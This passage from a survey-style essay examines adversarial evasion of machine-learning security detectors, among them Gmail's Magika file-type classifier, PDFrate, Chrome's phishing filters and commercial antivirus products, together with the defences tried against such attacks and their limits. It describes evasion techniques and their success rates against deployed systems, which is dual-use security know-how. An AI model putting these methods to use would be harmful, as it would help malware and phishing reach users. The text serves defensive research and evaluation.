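Nasr and colleagues also tried defending the model with adversarial training, in which the developer adds attacked files to the training data with their correct labels. They trained private models this way against attacks of 5, 10 and 15 bytes. Each model resisted attacks up to about the size it had trained on, but larger attacks succeeded nearly every time.

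The defence also reduced Magika's accuracy on unaltered files, from 99% to 97% with ten-byte training and to below 90% with fifteen-byte training. If the two-point drop held for Google's traffic, Magika would misidentify another two billion files in every 100 billion. A misidentified file may go to the wrong scanner, so defending against a rarer attack could let ordinary malware through.

Another defence, similarity unpairing, comes from Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*. They studied companies that keep a large model on their servers and put a smaller version on customers' phones, where an attacker can extract it. Across 19 pairs of image classifiers, access to the small model let attackers fool the large one with 10 to 100 times fewer queries. Unpairing trains the public model further with the loss

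*L* = *L*₁ + λ*C*

where *L*₁ measures its errors on the ordinary task, *C* measures how similar its gradients are to the private model's, and λ sets how much the similarity counts. The public model stays accurate but becomes a worse guide to the private one.

Unpairing had little effect on Magika's accuracy and weakened attacks built using only the released model. However, an attacker who knew about the defence could train more surrogate models the same way, and the attack became effective again as the number of surrogates grew.

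The defence that Google deployed uses a secret key to scramble the 1,536 bytes that the private model reads from each file. The scrambling step is borrowed from the encryption standard AES and works on blocks of 16 bytes. Google trains the model to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes. Full AES repeats its scrambling ten or more times, which would destroy the patterns that the model needs. Nasr and colleagues used one round, which did not greatly reduce accuracy and added less than a microsecond per file. One round would be far too weak to protect a message, but here the attacker never sees the scrambled bytes.

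*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) had already proposed a similar keyed-input defence for image classifiers, which also depends on the key staying secret. A key has an advantage over hidden reading positions because there are far too many keys to try. In the rough model above, scrambling with a different key removes most of what the surrogates share with the target, so averaging more surrogates helps the attacker little.

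Nasr and colleagues tested the defence with an attacker who trained 512 surrogates, each with its own key and seed. The attack succeeded 20% of the time when it changed 50 bytes. Some of those successes may not be due to transfer, because changing many bytes at random also confuses the model. This suggests that the attacker gained little from the published model. The defence would not stop someone who stole the key and the weights, and a patient attacker who could query the private model directly would do better than one relying on transfer.

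### One malicious PDF in Gmail

These percentages describe Magika alone. For Gmail, Nasr and colleagues offer a proof of concept. They altered a malicious PDF so that Magika no longer recognised it as a PDF, then emailed it to a second account they controlled, and Gmail delivered it.

The rest of Gmail's pipeline made the attack harder than it had been in the laboratory. The older file-type tools were still running, so the researchers had to make further changes to mislead those too. Gmail also has rules based on the file's name. It blocks some extensions immediately, and it appeared to send any file with a PDF extension straight to the PDF scanner, whatever Magika concluded. The researchers therefore had to send the file without its usual extension.

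The missing extension also creates a problem for the attacker when the recipient tries to open the file. The altered file opened normally in the PDF viewer on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the recipient to rename it, and some recipients would be suspicious of such a file.

A more serious problem is that Gmail's PDF scanner might have missed the file even without the changes meant to mislead the file-type tools. Nasr and colleagues picked a PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed, so that the signature check would not stop it. This fits their assumption that the attacker starts with new malware. According to the paper's diagram of the attack, Gmail would have detected the unaltered PDF, but the text includes no Gmail result for it. A better test would have been to send two copies under the same unusual name, one with the changes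 and one without. If Gmail had blocked only the unaltered copy, the altered one would likely have been delivered because it was misrouted.

The demonstration shows that a malicious PDF prepared in this way could reach a Gmail account. It leaves some doubt about whether misrouting was the reason, and it doesn't provide a success rate. Even if this was the only attempt, one success is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any true rate above 5%. The abstract makes the evidence seem stronger by reporting the 90% success rate against Magika and the delivery through Gmail in the same sentence.

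Nasr and colleagues report that none of their attacks still works against Gmail. However, their comparison of defences, like the 20% figure, comes from experiments on the classifier. The comparison would hold for Gmail only if the other routing rules and the scanners treated all the files that are still misidentified the same way.

### What access to the real system added

Nasr and colleagues call for testing attacks on real systems because machine-learning models are now part of products that do not appear to use machine learning. A Gmail user sees whether an attachment arrives, but has no reason to suspect that a file-type classifier, Magika, influenced the result. The researchers also think defenders should judge a component by its place in the system, so Magika can remain vulnerable to some attacks as long as it is no longer the easiest part of the pipeline to defeat.

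Their own study supports the first part of this argument well. A researcher building a stand-in for Gmail would probably have trained a malware detector, attacked that, and never thought of the router. Evtimov and colleagues had likewise found weaknesses in the code around deployed models. Sending files through Gmail also revealed the name-based rules, which no experiment on Magika could have shown. But the researchers took nearly all their measurements on copies of the model on their own computers. They used the live system to learn what to copy and which obstacles the copy left out.

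Cooperation also removed most of the usual reasons for avoiding live systems. The researchers got the Gmail team's permission before the test and sent malware only to themselves. They then worked with the team on the defence, which Google deployed before they published. They released the defence code but offer the attack code only to universities that ask. The Gmail team approved publication, which is normal for such work but means that readers depend on Google's account of its own product.

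### Publishing a model that is in use

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that publishing Magika may have made it easier to attack, but they think it also helped researchers study a real system and improve its defences. Google said in 2024 that it published Magika to help other software identify files more accurately and to give researchers a reliable tool. Outside developers then submitted more than 100 bug reports and proposed changes.

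Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, trace the general case for openness to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captures the system. They accept that hiding a well-designed system can make it somewhat harder to attack. But they object to relying on secrecy as the main protection, because a flaw exists whether or not anyone has published it, and outsiders who could report it can't examine the system. Gmail's new defence fits Kerckhoffs's principle fairly well, since its method is public and only the key and the private model are secret.

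The security company Elastic has made a similar choice. In *Why we release our security research*, it concedes that publishing a malware-detection model along with the EMBER dataset can help attackers, but it puts education and transparency for defenders first. EMBER was a benchmark, though, so an attacker who studied its model still had to hope that the attack would transfer to a product. Magika's weights were already running in Gmail, which removed that uncertainty.

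In Nasr and colleagues' tests, an attacker with the exact weights did far better than one with a single surrogate model trained with a different seed. That difference is the main argument against publishing production weights. Hong and colleagues' work suggests that releasing even a close relative of a production model carries a risk. They point out that a company could avoid this risk by building the public model from scratch with different data and a different design, but it would then have to maintain two training systems, and the public model would probably be less accurate.

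The Magika case is weaker evidence for the value of outside scrutiny than it first appears. Hall and colleagues cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's caution that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the faults promptly. Both happened here, but the people who studied Magika were Google's own staff, who could have had the weights without a public release. An outsider could have carried out the white-box attack on the published model, but would have needed Google's help to test it safely on Gmail and to deploy the keyed defence.

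Google has continued to publish Magika. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (November 2025) reports over a million downloads a month and describes a version that recognises more than 200 file types. Its listed improvements cover speed, accuracy and new formats, but not resistance to attack. The *Magika* project page also names VirusTotal and the malware-tracking project abuse.ch as users. Anyone who relies on the published weights for security decisions still faces white-box attackers. Such users would have to train their own model to adopt the keyed defence, and Google has not released the training data behind the study.

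The published Magika is now a stand-in for Gmail's classifier. Outsiders can still attack the published model with full knowledge of its parameters, but they would have to send files through Gmail to learn whether the attack works there.

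## Outside tests of commercial detectors

The Google researchers who attacked Gmail's file-type classifier had permission to test it and could work with the team that ran it. Most researchers can test a product only in the ways its vendor leaves open, and each way gives access to a different part of the product. They can rebuild it from published descriptions, extract the model from software on their own computer, install the product and scan files with it, or submit files to a service that runs many products at once.

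### PDFrate, attacked through a copy

PDFrate was a public online service that scored PDF files for signs of malware. Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, attacked it without access to its model. PDFrate used a random forest with 1,000 trees and 202 features. Its developers had described 135 of the features, and the roughly 10,000 files they had used for training were public. Šrndić and Laskov wrote their own code to compute the 135 features. They could change 68 of these features in a working PDF by inserting content that PDF readers ignore. They prepared every attack on their own computers and submitted only the finished files to PDFrate.

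The least-informed attacker knew only the features and had to collect about 10,000 other PDFs to train a surrogate. Better-informed attackers also knew the training files, the type of classifier, or both. Šrndić and Laskov tried two attacks. In the imitation attack, they gave a malicious file the feature values of each of 30 benign files in turn and kept the version that a local classifier scored as least suspicious. In the gradient attack, they used a support vector machine as the surrogate because a random forest has no usable gradients.

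Both attacks started from the same 100 malicious files. PDFrate had given 97 of these its maximum score of 100%.

| What the attacker knew | Attack | Median PDFrate score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Imitation | 42% |
| Features | Gradient | 34% |
| Features and type of classifier | Imitation | 37% |
| Features and training files | Gradient | 29% |
| Features, training files and type of classifier | Imitation | 28% |

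Most of the drop came from knowing the features. The least-informed attacker did not know a third of PDFrate's features and could not directly change another third, but their best attack still came within six points of the best attack overall.

The experiment also measured how well a stand-in predicts a deployed system. A local random forest that Šrndić and Laskov trained on their substitute files gave the imitation attack a median score of 18%, while PDFrate gave the same altered files 37%. When they trained the local forest on PDFrate's training files, the two medians were 29% and 28%. In both cases the local forest lacked 67 of PDFrate's features, so the training data mattered much more than the missing features. A researcher with only the substitute data would have been right that the attack worked but would have overestimated its effect.

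Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem. The support vector machine trained on the substitute files was 99.5% accurate on files from that collection but only 61% on PDFrate's training files.

PDFrate's developers did not set a threshold for calling a file malicious, so these scores are not evasion rates. With a threshold of 50%, at least three-quarters of the altered files would have passed as benign in every attack except imitation by the least-informed attacker.

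PDFrate's developers had proposed adding simulated attacks to the training data as a defence. Šrndić and Laskov tested this on a local copy. The defence worked well against the attack it simulated, but accuracy fell below 10% against their imitation attack. The simulated attack also existed only in feature space. When they tried to produce real PDFs with the required features, the attack had little effect, because changing one feature altered others and they could change only five of the ten most important features.

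PDFrate was easier to copy than most commercial products. It came from a research group, kept the same training data, showed users an exact score, and had no other stages besides the classifier. Šrndić and Laskov chose it partly for these reasons and noted that better-known detectors use features that are secret or harder to control. The close match between 29% and 28% therefore shows how good a copy can be when a detector's developers have published nearly everything needed to make one.

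### Phishing filters inside the browser

Google's Chrome browser includes a phishing filter that runs on the user's computer, so anyone who installs Chrome also has the model. Liang, Su and colleagues (2016), in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, extracted the model from Chromium, the browser's open-source version. The model was a logistic regression with 2,130 weighted rules about a page's address, structure and wording. Google had disguised the 1,009 features behind the rules with a one-way hash, but the researchers recovered 815 of them, enough to read 1,807 rules in full. They then added or removed features in 100 real phishing pages, and all 100 evaded the filter.

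This experiment did not depend on transfer because, as with the published version of Magika, the researchers had the same model that was protecting users. But the model was only one part of Chrome's protection. The browser first compared a page's address with lists of known malicious sites. If the address was not listed, the local model scored the page. If the score was at least 0.5, Chrome sent the address to Google's servers, which could analyse the page further, and blocked the page only if the servers confirmed that it was phishing. Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*, add that Google retrained the model every day and sent new weights to users.

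The 100% therefore applies to the local filter, and the attack's effect on users depends on the other stages. As an invented example, suppose 100 people try to visit a phishing page. The lists stop 80 of them, and the local filter and server check together stop half of the other 20, so ten people see the page. If an attack defeats the local filter every time, twice as many people see the page, but the lists still protect the other 80. The real effect could be larger, because a page with a low score is never sent to the servers, and Google may then take longer to add it to the lists.

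Lei and colleagues attacked the same filter knowing its rules and their weights, knowing only the rules, and knowing neither. All three attacks succeeded every time, and the altered pages kept their appearance and functions. The attacker who knew neither could still see the exact score and make unlimited queries, which is realistic for software on the attacker's own computer but much less so for a server.

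Lei and colleagues also tried the altered pages on TrafficLight, a phishing detector from the security company Bitdefender. In the most successful of several attacks, 81.25% of the pages evaded it. This shows that an attack prepared on one company's filter can work against another's. The two products may rely on similar features, but the researchers could not check because TrafficLight's workings are secret.

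Google later added a neural network that examines a small screenshot of each page. Miao, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, extracted this model too and rebuilt it in a form that provides gradients. The rebuilt version agreed with the original on all 20 pages they compared. They then made slight visual changes to 135 phishing pages that the image classifier had detected, and all 135 evaded it.

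A page also had to get past the address lists and the older filter, but Miao and colleagues report that the 2016 evasion technique still worked against that filter. Their sample included only pages the image classifier had already caught, so it does not show how much phishing the classifier normally stops. They also found that, with simple defences, the classifier again detected most of the altered pages. Those defences may not hold against a different attack, since PDFrate's defence failed as soon as the attack changed.

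These studies are strong evidence that deployed detectors can be vulnerable, because the weakness was in the model people were using. They provide less evidence about how many phishing pages would have reached users, since the researchers studied the local models and not the lists and servers used alongside them.

### Research models and antivirus products

Antivirus products are harder to take apart, so researchers usually install them and scan files. In *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) compared four commercial products with two research models, MalConv and a simpler model based on short byte sequences. They trained the research models on about two million files. They then made up to ten random changes to each of 1,000 malicious programs, stopping if the detector labelled the program benign. The changes were meant to preserve the programs' behaviour.

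Only three programs evaded the byte-sequence model, and 20 evaded MalConv. At least 130 evaded each of the commercial products, and 783 evaded one of them.

Fleshman and colleagues conclude that machine-learning models may be more robust than antivirus products to this kind of modification, but their other tests complicate the comparison. In one, they packed the test programs, compressing each into a form that unpacks itself when run. Legitimate software companies also do this. The table shows how packing affected each detector.

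| Detector | Malware caught | Packed malware caught | Clean files flagged | Packed clean files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-sequence model | 98.7% | 95.0% | 7.9% | 25.2% |
| MalConv | 97.2% | 92.2% | 9.3% | 31.9% |
| AV1 | 99.5% | 60.8% | 5.7% | 3.0% |
| AV2 | 64.9% | 56.5% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| AV3 | 80.5% | 57.6% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| AV4 | 91.9% | 95.2% | 6.2% | 6.6% |

The research models still caught most packed malware, but they also flagged a quarter to a third of the packed clean files. They had partly learned to treat packing as a sign of malware, probably because most of the packed files in their training data were malicious. Three of the products missed more malware but raised hardly any additional false alarms, a tradeoff that a vendor whose customers run packed software might reasonably prefer.

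The research models also flagged more clean files before packing. Malware therefore had to look much more benign to evade them than to evade AV2 or AV3. This helps explain the models' advantage over those two products, but not over AV1, which flagged nearly as many clean files and still let through 783 altered programs.

In another test, the researchers inserted malicious code into 13,560 clean programs. Three of the products flagged 1% each of the infected programs. The research models flagged 15% and 19%, but they had already flagged nearly all of those programs when they were clean. AV4 did best, flagging an additional 22% of the programs after infection. Fleshman and colleagues suspect that its vendor had prepared for this technique. Whether the research models or the products were more robust thus depended on the attack.

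In a later study of modified malware, commercial antivirus products looked stronger than research models, reversing the earlier result. *MAB-MALWARE* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that learns which changes work and reuses them on other files. The attack got 97.7% of the malicious programs past MalConv and 74.4% past EMBER, a research model based on decision trees, but only 32% to 48% past three installed antivirus products.

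The difference probably comes mostly from the attacks, since a model can resist random changes almost perfectly and still fail against an attacker who learns from earlier attempts. Fleshman and colleagues chose changes at random and allowed at most ten. Song and colleagues allowed more attempts and kept content that had already worked on other programs. The two studies also used different copies of MalConv.

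Song and colleagues also examined why each evasion worked. They removed the unnecessary changes from each altered file. The research models mostly failed when the attacker added enough content to change the overall mix of bytes in a file. Much smaller changes were often enough to evade the commercial products. Changing a single byte worked for 33 files against one product, 32 against another and three against the third. Such changes probably broke an exact match with a known threat.

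These different weaknesses explain why attacks transferred so poorly between the research models and the products. More than 80% of the files that evaded one research model also evaded the other, even though one model reads raw bytes and the other uses calculated features. Less than 7% transferred between the research models and the products. PDFrate had been much easier to attack using a surrogate because the researchers knew most of its features. Success on two research models is weak evidence that an attack will work against an antivirus product that uses unknown features and signatures as well as machine learning.

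### Whether the best attack stays the best

Even if evasion rates change, a laboratory test might still identify the most effective attack. Song and colleagues compared their learned attack with random choices from the same set of changes. Learning raised the evasion rate greatly on the research models, but by only eight or nine percentage points on two products, and it made almost no difference on the third by the end. The learned attack was still at least as good as random choice, but most of its success against the products came from the available changes and repeated attempts. Fleshman and colleagues similarly found that adding a learning algorithm to their random changes did not alter the results.

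In *MERLIN*, Quertier, Marais and colleagues (2022) compared two learning algorithms, DQN and REINFORCE, with random changes. They tested the attacks with 500 malicious programs on each research model, but with only 50 on a commercial antivirus product, which took much longer to respond.

| Attack | EMBER | MalConv | Commercial product |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 80% | 100% | 70% |
| DQN | 67% | 100% | 30% |
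| Random changes | 25% | 76% | 50% |

REINFORCE came first or joint first throughout. DQN did much better than random changes on EMBER but worse on the product. Quertier and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the detectors' different outputs. The research models return a score, so DQN could learn how much each change helped. The product returned only "malicious" or "benign", so DQN credited only the last change before a success. It then repeated that change on new files, even when earlier changes had contributed more to the evasion. A laboratory test that gives the attacker scores can therefore favour an attack that would do badly without them.

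In *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection*, Louthánová, Kozák and colleagues (2023) prepared five attacks on research models and submitted the altered files to VirusTotal. They reported results for nine engines and counted only files that all the selected engines had detected before the changes.

| Attack | Lowest evasion rate | Average | Highest evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
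| Gym-malware | 19.0% | 44.1% | 67.2% |
| GAMMA, new sections | 1.2% | 10.9% | 43.6% |
| Full DOS | 0.7% | 1.3% | 4.1% |
| Partial DOS | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| GAMMA, padding | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.8% |

Gym-malware, which uses reinforcement learning to choose from a range of changes, did best against all nine engines. In Song and colleagues' experiments, it had done worst on the research models, while a version of GAMMA, which inserts content from benign programs, had evaded MalConv 63.6% of the time and EMBER 50.0% of the time.

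This comparison has two weaknesses. First, Song and colleagues ran GAMMA directly against each target, whereas Louthánová and colleagues prepared it on MalConv and relied on transfer. Second, Gym-malware often breaks the files it changes. When Song and colleagues applied single changes from its toolkit and ran the results in a sandbox, only 93 of 253 files still behaved like the originals. With their own versions of the changes, 217 of 225 did.

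Louthánová and colleagues discarded files that VirusTotal could not analyse, but a broken program can still produce an ordinary scan result, and an engine that labels it benign may be right. If only 37% of Gym-malware's evasive files worked, its average would fall from 44% to about 16%. That is still above GAMMA's 11%, but the calculation assumes that broken files are equally common among successes and failures, and that all of GAMMA's files worked. The reversal may be real, but researchers would need to run every evasive file to confirm it.

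The products also rank differently depending on the attack. The engine labelled AV4 did worst against Gym-malware, missing 67.2% of the altered files, but second best against GAMMA's new sections, missing 4.4%. A buyer who saw only one of these results would misjudge how AV4 handles the other attack.

These studies give some support to using laboratory tests to find promising attacks, since REINFORCE and the attack by Song and colleagues both did well against commercial products. They give much less support to using laboratory rankings to choose among attacks or defences. The evasion rates describe products as they were between 2018 and 2023. Vendors have had years to change their models and signatures since then, so the rates should not be used as estimates for current products.

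### What VirusTotal and static scans leave out

VirusTotal's engines differ from installed products, which affects how to read these rates. *Beyond the Hype* (Bridges, Oesch and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier study by Zhu and colleagues that compared 36 desktop products with their VirusTotal versions. On average, the VirusTotal versions caught more malware but raised more false alarms. *AI ATAC 1* (Bridges, Weber and colleagues, 2023) reports the same result in its introduction but the opposite in its review of earlier work, so it is clearer that the versions differ than in which direction.

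If the VirusTotal versions are stricter, a file that evades one of them might evade the desktop scanner more easily. But the desktop product may also monitor what the file does when opened, which a scan on VirusTotal does not test. An evasion rate measured on VirusTotal could therefore understate how often files evade the desktop scanner and overstate how often they evade the whole product.

Submitting a file can also change later results. Song and colleagues avoided VirusTotal because many vendors use submitted files to retrain their models, and altered malware might contaminate the training data.

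Installing the products avoids some of these problems, but researchers often disable part of the protection. Fleshman and colleagues switched off cloud features so that the products would not upload their private files. Song and colleagues sent all network traffic to a simulated internet so that the malware could not spread. The 32% to 48% that Song and colleagues reported therefore applies to static scanners without normal access to their vendors' servers.

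A small additional test shows how much the missing stages can matter. Song and colleagues altered 30 ransomware programs, which encrypt a victim's files and demand payment, so that they evaded the static scanners. When the researchers ran the programs, two of the products blocked them. The third stopped none, and the malware encrypted the files on the test computer. The third product's online version, which had access to its cloud service, detected all 30.

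Song and colleagues call this a preliminary test. Thirty detections out of 30 are compatible with an evasion rate of up to about 11% among similar files. The attack also targeted only static scanners, so the result does not show how the products would handle malware altered to hide its behaviour.

*AI ATAC 1* is a better model for testing whole products on a computer. The US Navy commissioned this competition, in which researchers tested eight commercial tools with 100,000 files, half of them malicious. For each trial, they started a fresh virtual machine with one tool installed, delivered a file, and waited about 90 seconds. They then ran the file and waited about 90 seconds more. The researchers completed all 800,000 trials in about five days by running some 2,000 virtual machines at once.

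One tool apparently examined a file only after someone ran it, and then took about nine seconds to classify it. It would have scored zero on a test limited to static scanning.

The six tools that protect individual computers detected 45% to 65% of the malware. All eight tools had a precision of about 99% or higher, so few of their alarms were false. The four machine-learning tools for individual computers caught 28% to 46% of about 1,000 new malicious programs, while the two signature-based ones caught about 4%. In the earlier *Beyond the Hype* experiment, which used 3,536 files, four products detected 34% to 55% of the malware.

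These figures are far below those in commercial tests, one of which reported an industry average of 99.8% for new malware in 2022. The choice of files probably explains much of the difference. The *AI ATAC 1* files covered many types, and several tools detected little beyond Windows programs and office documents. The researchers also made little effort to ensure that each malicious file ran as its creator intended. A behavioural detector can't recognise an attack that never starts, so inactive malware may partly explain the low rates.

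*AI ATAC 1* is relevant to how other studies select their files, although it did not test evasion attacks. Song and colleagues used malware that more than 80% of VirusTotal's engines detected, and Louthánová and colleagues used only malware that every selected product detected. These choices help isolate the effect of an attack, but they exclude the harder malware that products already miss, much as laboratory datasets exclude the difficult programs that behavioural detectors face on users' machines.

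### Small samples and unnamed products

DQN's 30% success rate in *MERLIN* means that 15 of 50 files evaded the product. If another 50 files had been chosen, the number could easily have been different. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For *k* successes in *n* attempts, with *p* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, Wilson's formula for this interval is

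(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 50, the interval runs from 19% to 44%. The next table applies the formula to other results.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DQN against the product, 15 of 50 | 30% | 19% to 44% |
| Random changes against the product, 25 of 50 | 50% | 37% to 63% |
| REINFORCE against the product, 35 of 50 | 70% | 56% to 81% |
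| The same 30% from a larger test, 300 of 1,000 | 30% | 27% to 33% |
| Google's older phishing filter, 100 of 100 | 100% | 96% to 100% |

The evidence that REINFORCE beats DQN on this product is strong, but the evidence that random changes beat DQN is weaker. If the two groups of files are treated as independent, a lead at least as large as that of random changes over DQN would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and the figure is the same for REINFORCE's lead over random changes. Because *MERLIN* used the same test files for each attack, a file-by-file comparison could be more informative, but it requires knowing which files each attack succeeded on.

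A sample of 50 files can be large enough to show that an attack can succeed or to reveal a large difference between attacks, but it is too small to support a claim about how often an attack succeeds. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many files.

Testing 10,000 files on one product could measure an attack's evasion rate against that product very precisely and still give a badly wrong estimate for another. In the VirusTotal comparison, Gym-malware's evasion rate had a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points across the nine engines, while the uncertainty from the choice of files was only about two points for each engine. (The paper gives the sample as 530 files, but its percentages fit a total of 894. The conclusion is the same either way.)

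Readers usually can't find out which product a study tested. Fleshman et al. withheld the names because the licences barred them from naming the products in a comparison. The vendors in *Beyond the Hype* provided licences on condition that the results stayed anonymous, and the *AI ATAC 1* competition had a similar agreement. Song et al., Quertier et al. and Louthánová et al. also didn't name the products they tested.

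Leaving products unnamed allows tests that vendors might otherwise refuse, but makes the results much harder to check. Nobody outside the research team can repeat the test on the same version, and readers can't tell whether AV1 in one study is AV3 in another. Buyers can't use the results to choose a product, and nobody can tell whether a particular vendor later fixed a weakness. Google's phishing filter was identified by name and had a public code base, so Miao and colleagues could test it seven years after the first attack, and they found that the old technique still worked.

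## What attackers and practitioners do in practice

Researchers who test commercial products learn how well their own attacks work, but not which attacks criminals use. The best evidence on that comes from security companies, which see real attacks every day but cannot record the ones they miss.

### Phishing pages that left a commercial detector uncertain

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for signs that criminals use the gradient-based methods common in research. Apruzzese had also led the *SpacePhish* experiments, but this time the team included staff at Meta and the antivirus company Norton.

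The researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two reports, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then examined a security company's detector that identifies phishing pages by their appearance. It combines several image classifiers with separate tasks, such as recognising logos or finding login forms. The detector gives each page a score, and human analysts review pages with inconclusive scores.

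In July 2022 the detector examined hundreds of thousands of pages and was uncertain about 9,174 that imitated the 40 most popular targets. Apruzzese and colleagues looked through screenshots of these pages for possible adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model go wrong. They stopped when they had 100 candidates, after about 4,600 pages. They saw no sign of an evasion attempt in the other 98% or so of the pages they viewed, which looked unlike the detector's training data for other reasons, such as a company's new logo.

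They then worked out how each of the 100 pages might have confused the detector. Some pages used more than one method.

| Method | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login wording | 6 |
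| Masking | 3 |

Many of these methods interfere with software that reads text in images, and phishers have used them for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that it makes sense for attackers to prefer such methods to ones that need more computation. The website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of all 100 pages, so others can check the classification.

Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot prove that no attacker used gradients. An attacker could have blurred a logo by guesswork or by calculation, and they say the only way to be sure would be to ask the attacker. In the slides for their 2023 conference talk, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

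Their method also made gradient-based attacks hard to find. They looked only at pages the detector was uncertain about, so the sample excluded any page it confidently labelled benign. They also chose the 100 pages by eye, although researchers often use gradients to find changes that people cannot see. The study is therefore good evidence that phishers use simple methods, but much weaker evidence that they use nothing else.

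Simple methods still work against newer research detectors. *TraceScope* (2026) reports that detectors that rely on logo recognition caught at most about 12% of phishing pages that had no logo. The paper's own system, which also examines a page's code and behaviour, caught 56% of them.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* cites Apruzzese and colleagues as saying that there is no concrete evidence of attackers using gradients to evade intrusion detection. But the web pages they examined came from a phishing detector and provide little evidence about attacks on networks.

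### Facebook's four layers

Apruzzese and colleagues also describe how Facebook stops spam. Their example is a spammer who wants to post a pornographic image with a link. Researchers usually model this as an attack on one classifier, which examines the post and immediately returns a verdict. Facebook has four layers of defence, and the spammer has to get through all of them:

- the automation layer checks whether a script or bot is acting
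- the access layer checks whether the account is fake or stolen
- the activity layer looks for behaviour typical of spammers, such as acting unusually fast
- the application layer examines the content of the post.

Only the last layer of Facebook's system resembles the classifier in most research. Each layer can combine several models with handwritten rules, and the layers share information. For example, if an account looks suspicious but not suspicious enough to block, Facebook may limit how often it can post. A further step determines the response, which might be to ban the user, remove the post, ask for proof that the user is human, or wait.

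A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post can get different responses at different times, so it is hard to learn from repeated attempts. Closing accounts also limits the number of attempts. If Facebook closes an account after three independent tries, an attack that succeeds 5% of the time has only a 14% chance of getting through at least once. The spammer could continue with new accounts, but would have to obtain them and get each one past the access layer.

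The description comes from people with inside knowledge and shows what a single-classifier stand-in leaves out. It doesn't show how well Facebook's defences work, because it includes no figures on how much spam each layer stops or how much gets through. Apruzzese and colleagues also warn against assuming that a complicated system is secure. The commercial phishing detector had many parts too, but a blurred logo could still confuse it.

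### Research papers and practitioners' priorities

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed papers from the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 to find out how closely research reflects such systems. Of 1,549 papers, 88 were about attacks on machine learning or defences against them, and 78 of those considered only deep learning, meaning neural networks. Of the 88 papers, 63% used images as test data, only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, and a fifth included experiments on real machine-learning systems.

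Only about four of the 88 papers studied security detectors, so the figure of 78 papers is weak evidence about research on them. Malware research often uses linear models and decision trees, as with Drebin and EMBER. Deep learning can also be realistic, since the commercial phishing detector relied on it. The small share of experiments on real systems is better evidence of a gap between research and practice. Apruzzese and colleagues stress that each paper may be correct on its own terms and that they are concerned with what the field as a whole neglects.

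They also found that researchers use the same terms for very different attackers. In one paper, a "black-box" attacker has no data for training a surrogate, while in another the attacker already has trained models for the same task. Their success rates could differ greatly, so comparing results by the label alone may mislead readers.

Many practitioners give these attacks a low priority. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 28 companies by Kumar and colleagues, in which most participants did not know how to respond to attacks on machine learning. Grosse and colleagues later asked hundreds of practitioners about defences, and in 2022 summed up the general attitude as "Why do so?" Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that the expensive part for a criminal is building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious common pattern, not computing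 an altered input. He also asked why a company should prioritise this threat when many more common attacks already get past detectors.

However, low concern does not prove that the risk is low. In another survey cited by Apruzzese and colleagues, many developers said they had never thought about securing their models. People who have not considered an attack are unlikely to look for it or report it.

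A later survey, *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), avoids part of this problem by asking how companies use AI. Grosse and colleagues compared answers from 271 practitioners with the assumptions behind six widely studied types of attack. All six types could apply in practice, but researchers often assumed attackers had information they would rarely be able to get. Practitioners can report who has access to their models and data even if they know nothing about evasion attacks, so their answers about access are more useful for designing a testbed than their opinions about the threat.

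### Human effort in a phishing contest

Attackers also have to pay for labour or do the work themselves. In the review by Apruzzese and colleagues, 27% of the papers did not mention economics. According to their slides, only three papers gave a cost in dollars, and those figures covered expenses but not people's time. Researchers more often measure the effort of an attack by the number of queries the attacker submits to the detector.

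The 2021 MLSEC contest shows how misleading query counts can be. Companies working on machine-learning security gave contestants ten phishing pages and seven detectors. Contestants had to alter each page's code to evade every detector without changing how the page looked in a browser. They could see the probability of phishing that each detector assigned to a page, and a probability below 0.1 counted as an evasion. The organisers ranked teams by number of evasions, then by fewest queries.

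Four teams achieved all 70 evasions, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Two researchers from the security company Kaspersky won, and one person working alone came third. Both teams relied only on their expertise in how web pages work. The fourth team probably automated its attack.

The winners made 47% fewer queries than the third-placed contestant, but they submitted their last attempt on day 42, while the third-placed contestant submitted theirs on day 12. If both winners worked throughout, they spent 84 person-days, seven times as many as the third-placed contestant (the paper says eight times). The real difference was probably smaller, because the winners waited to see how their rivals were doing.

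A simple measure of cost includes both queries and labour:

cost = queries × price per query + hours × hourly wage

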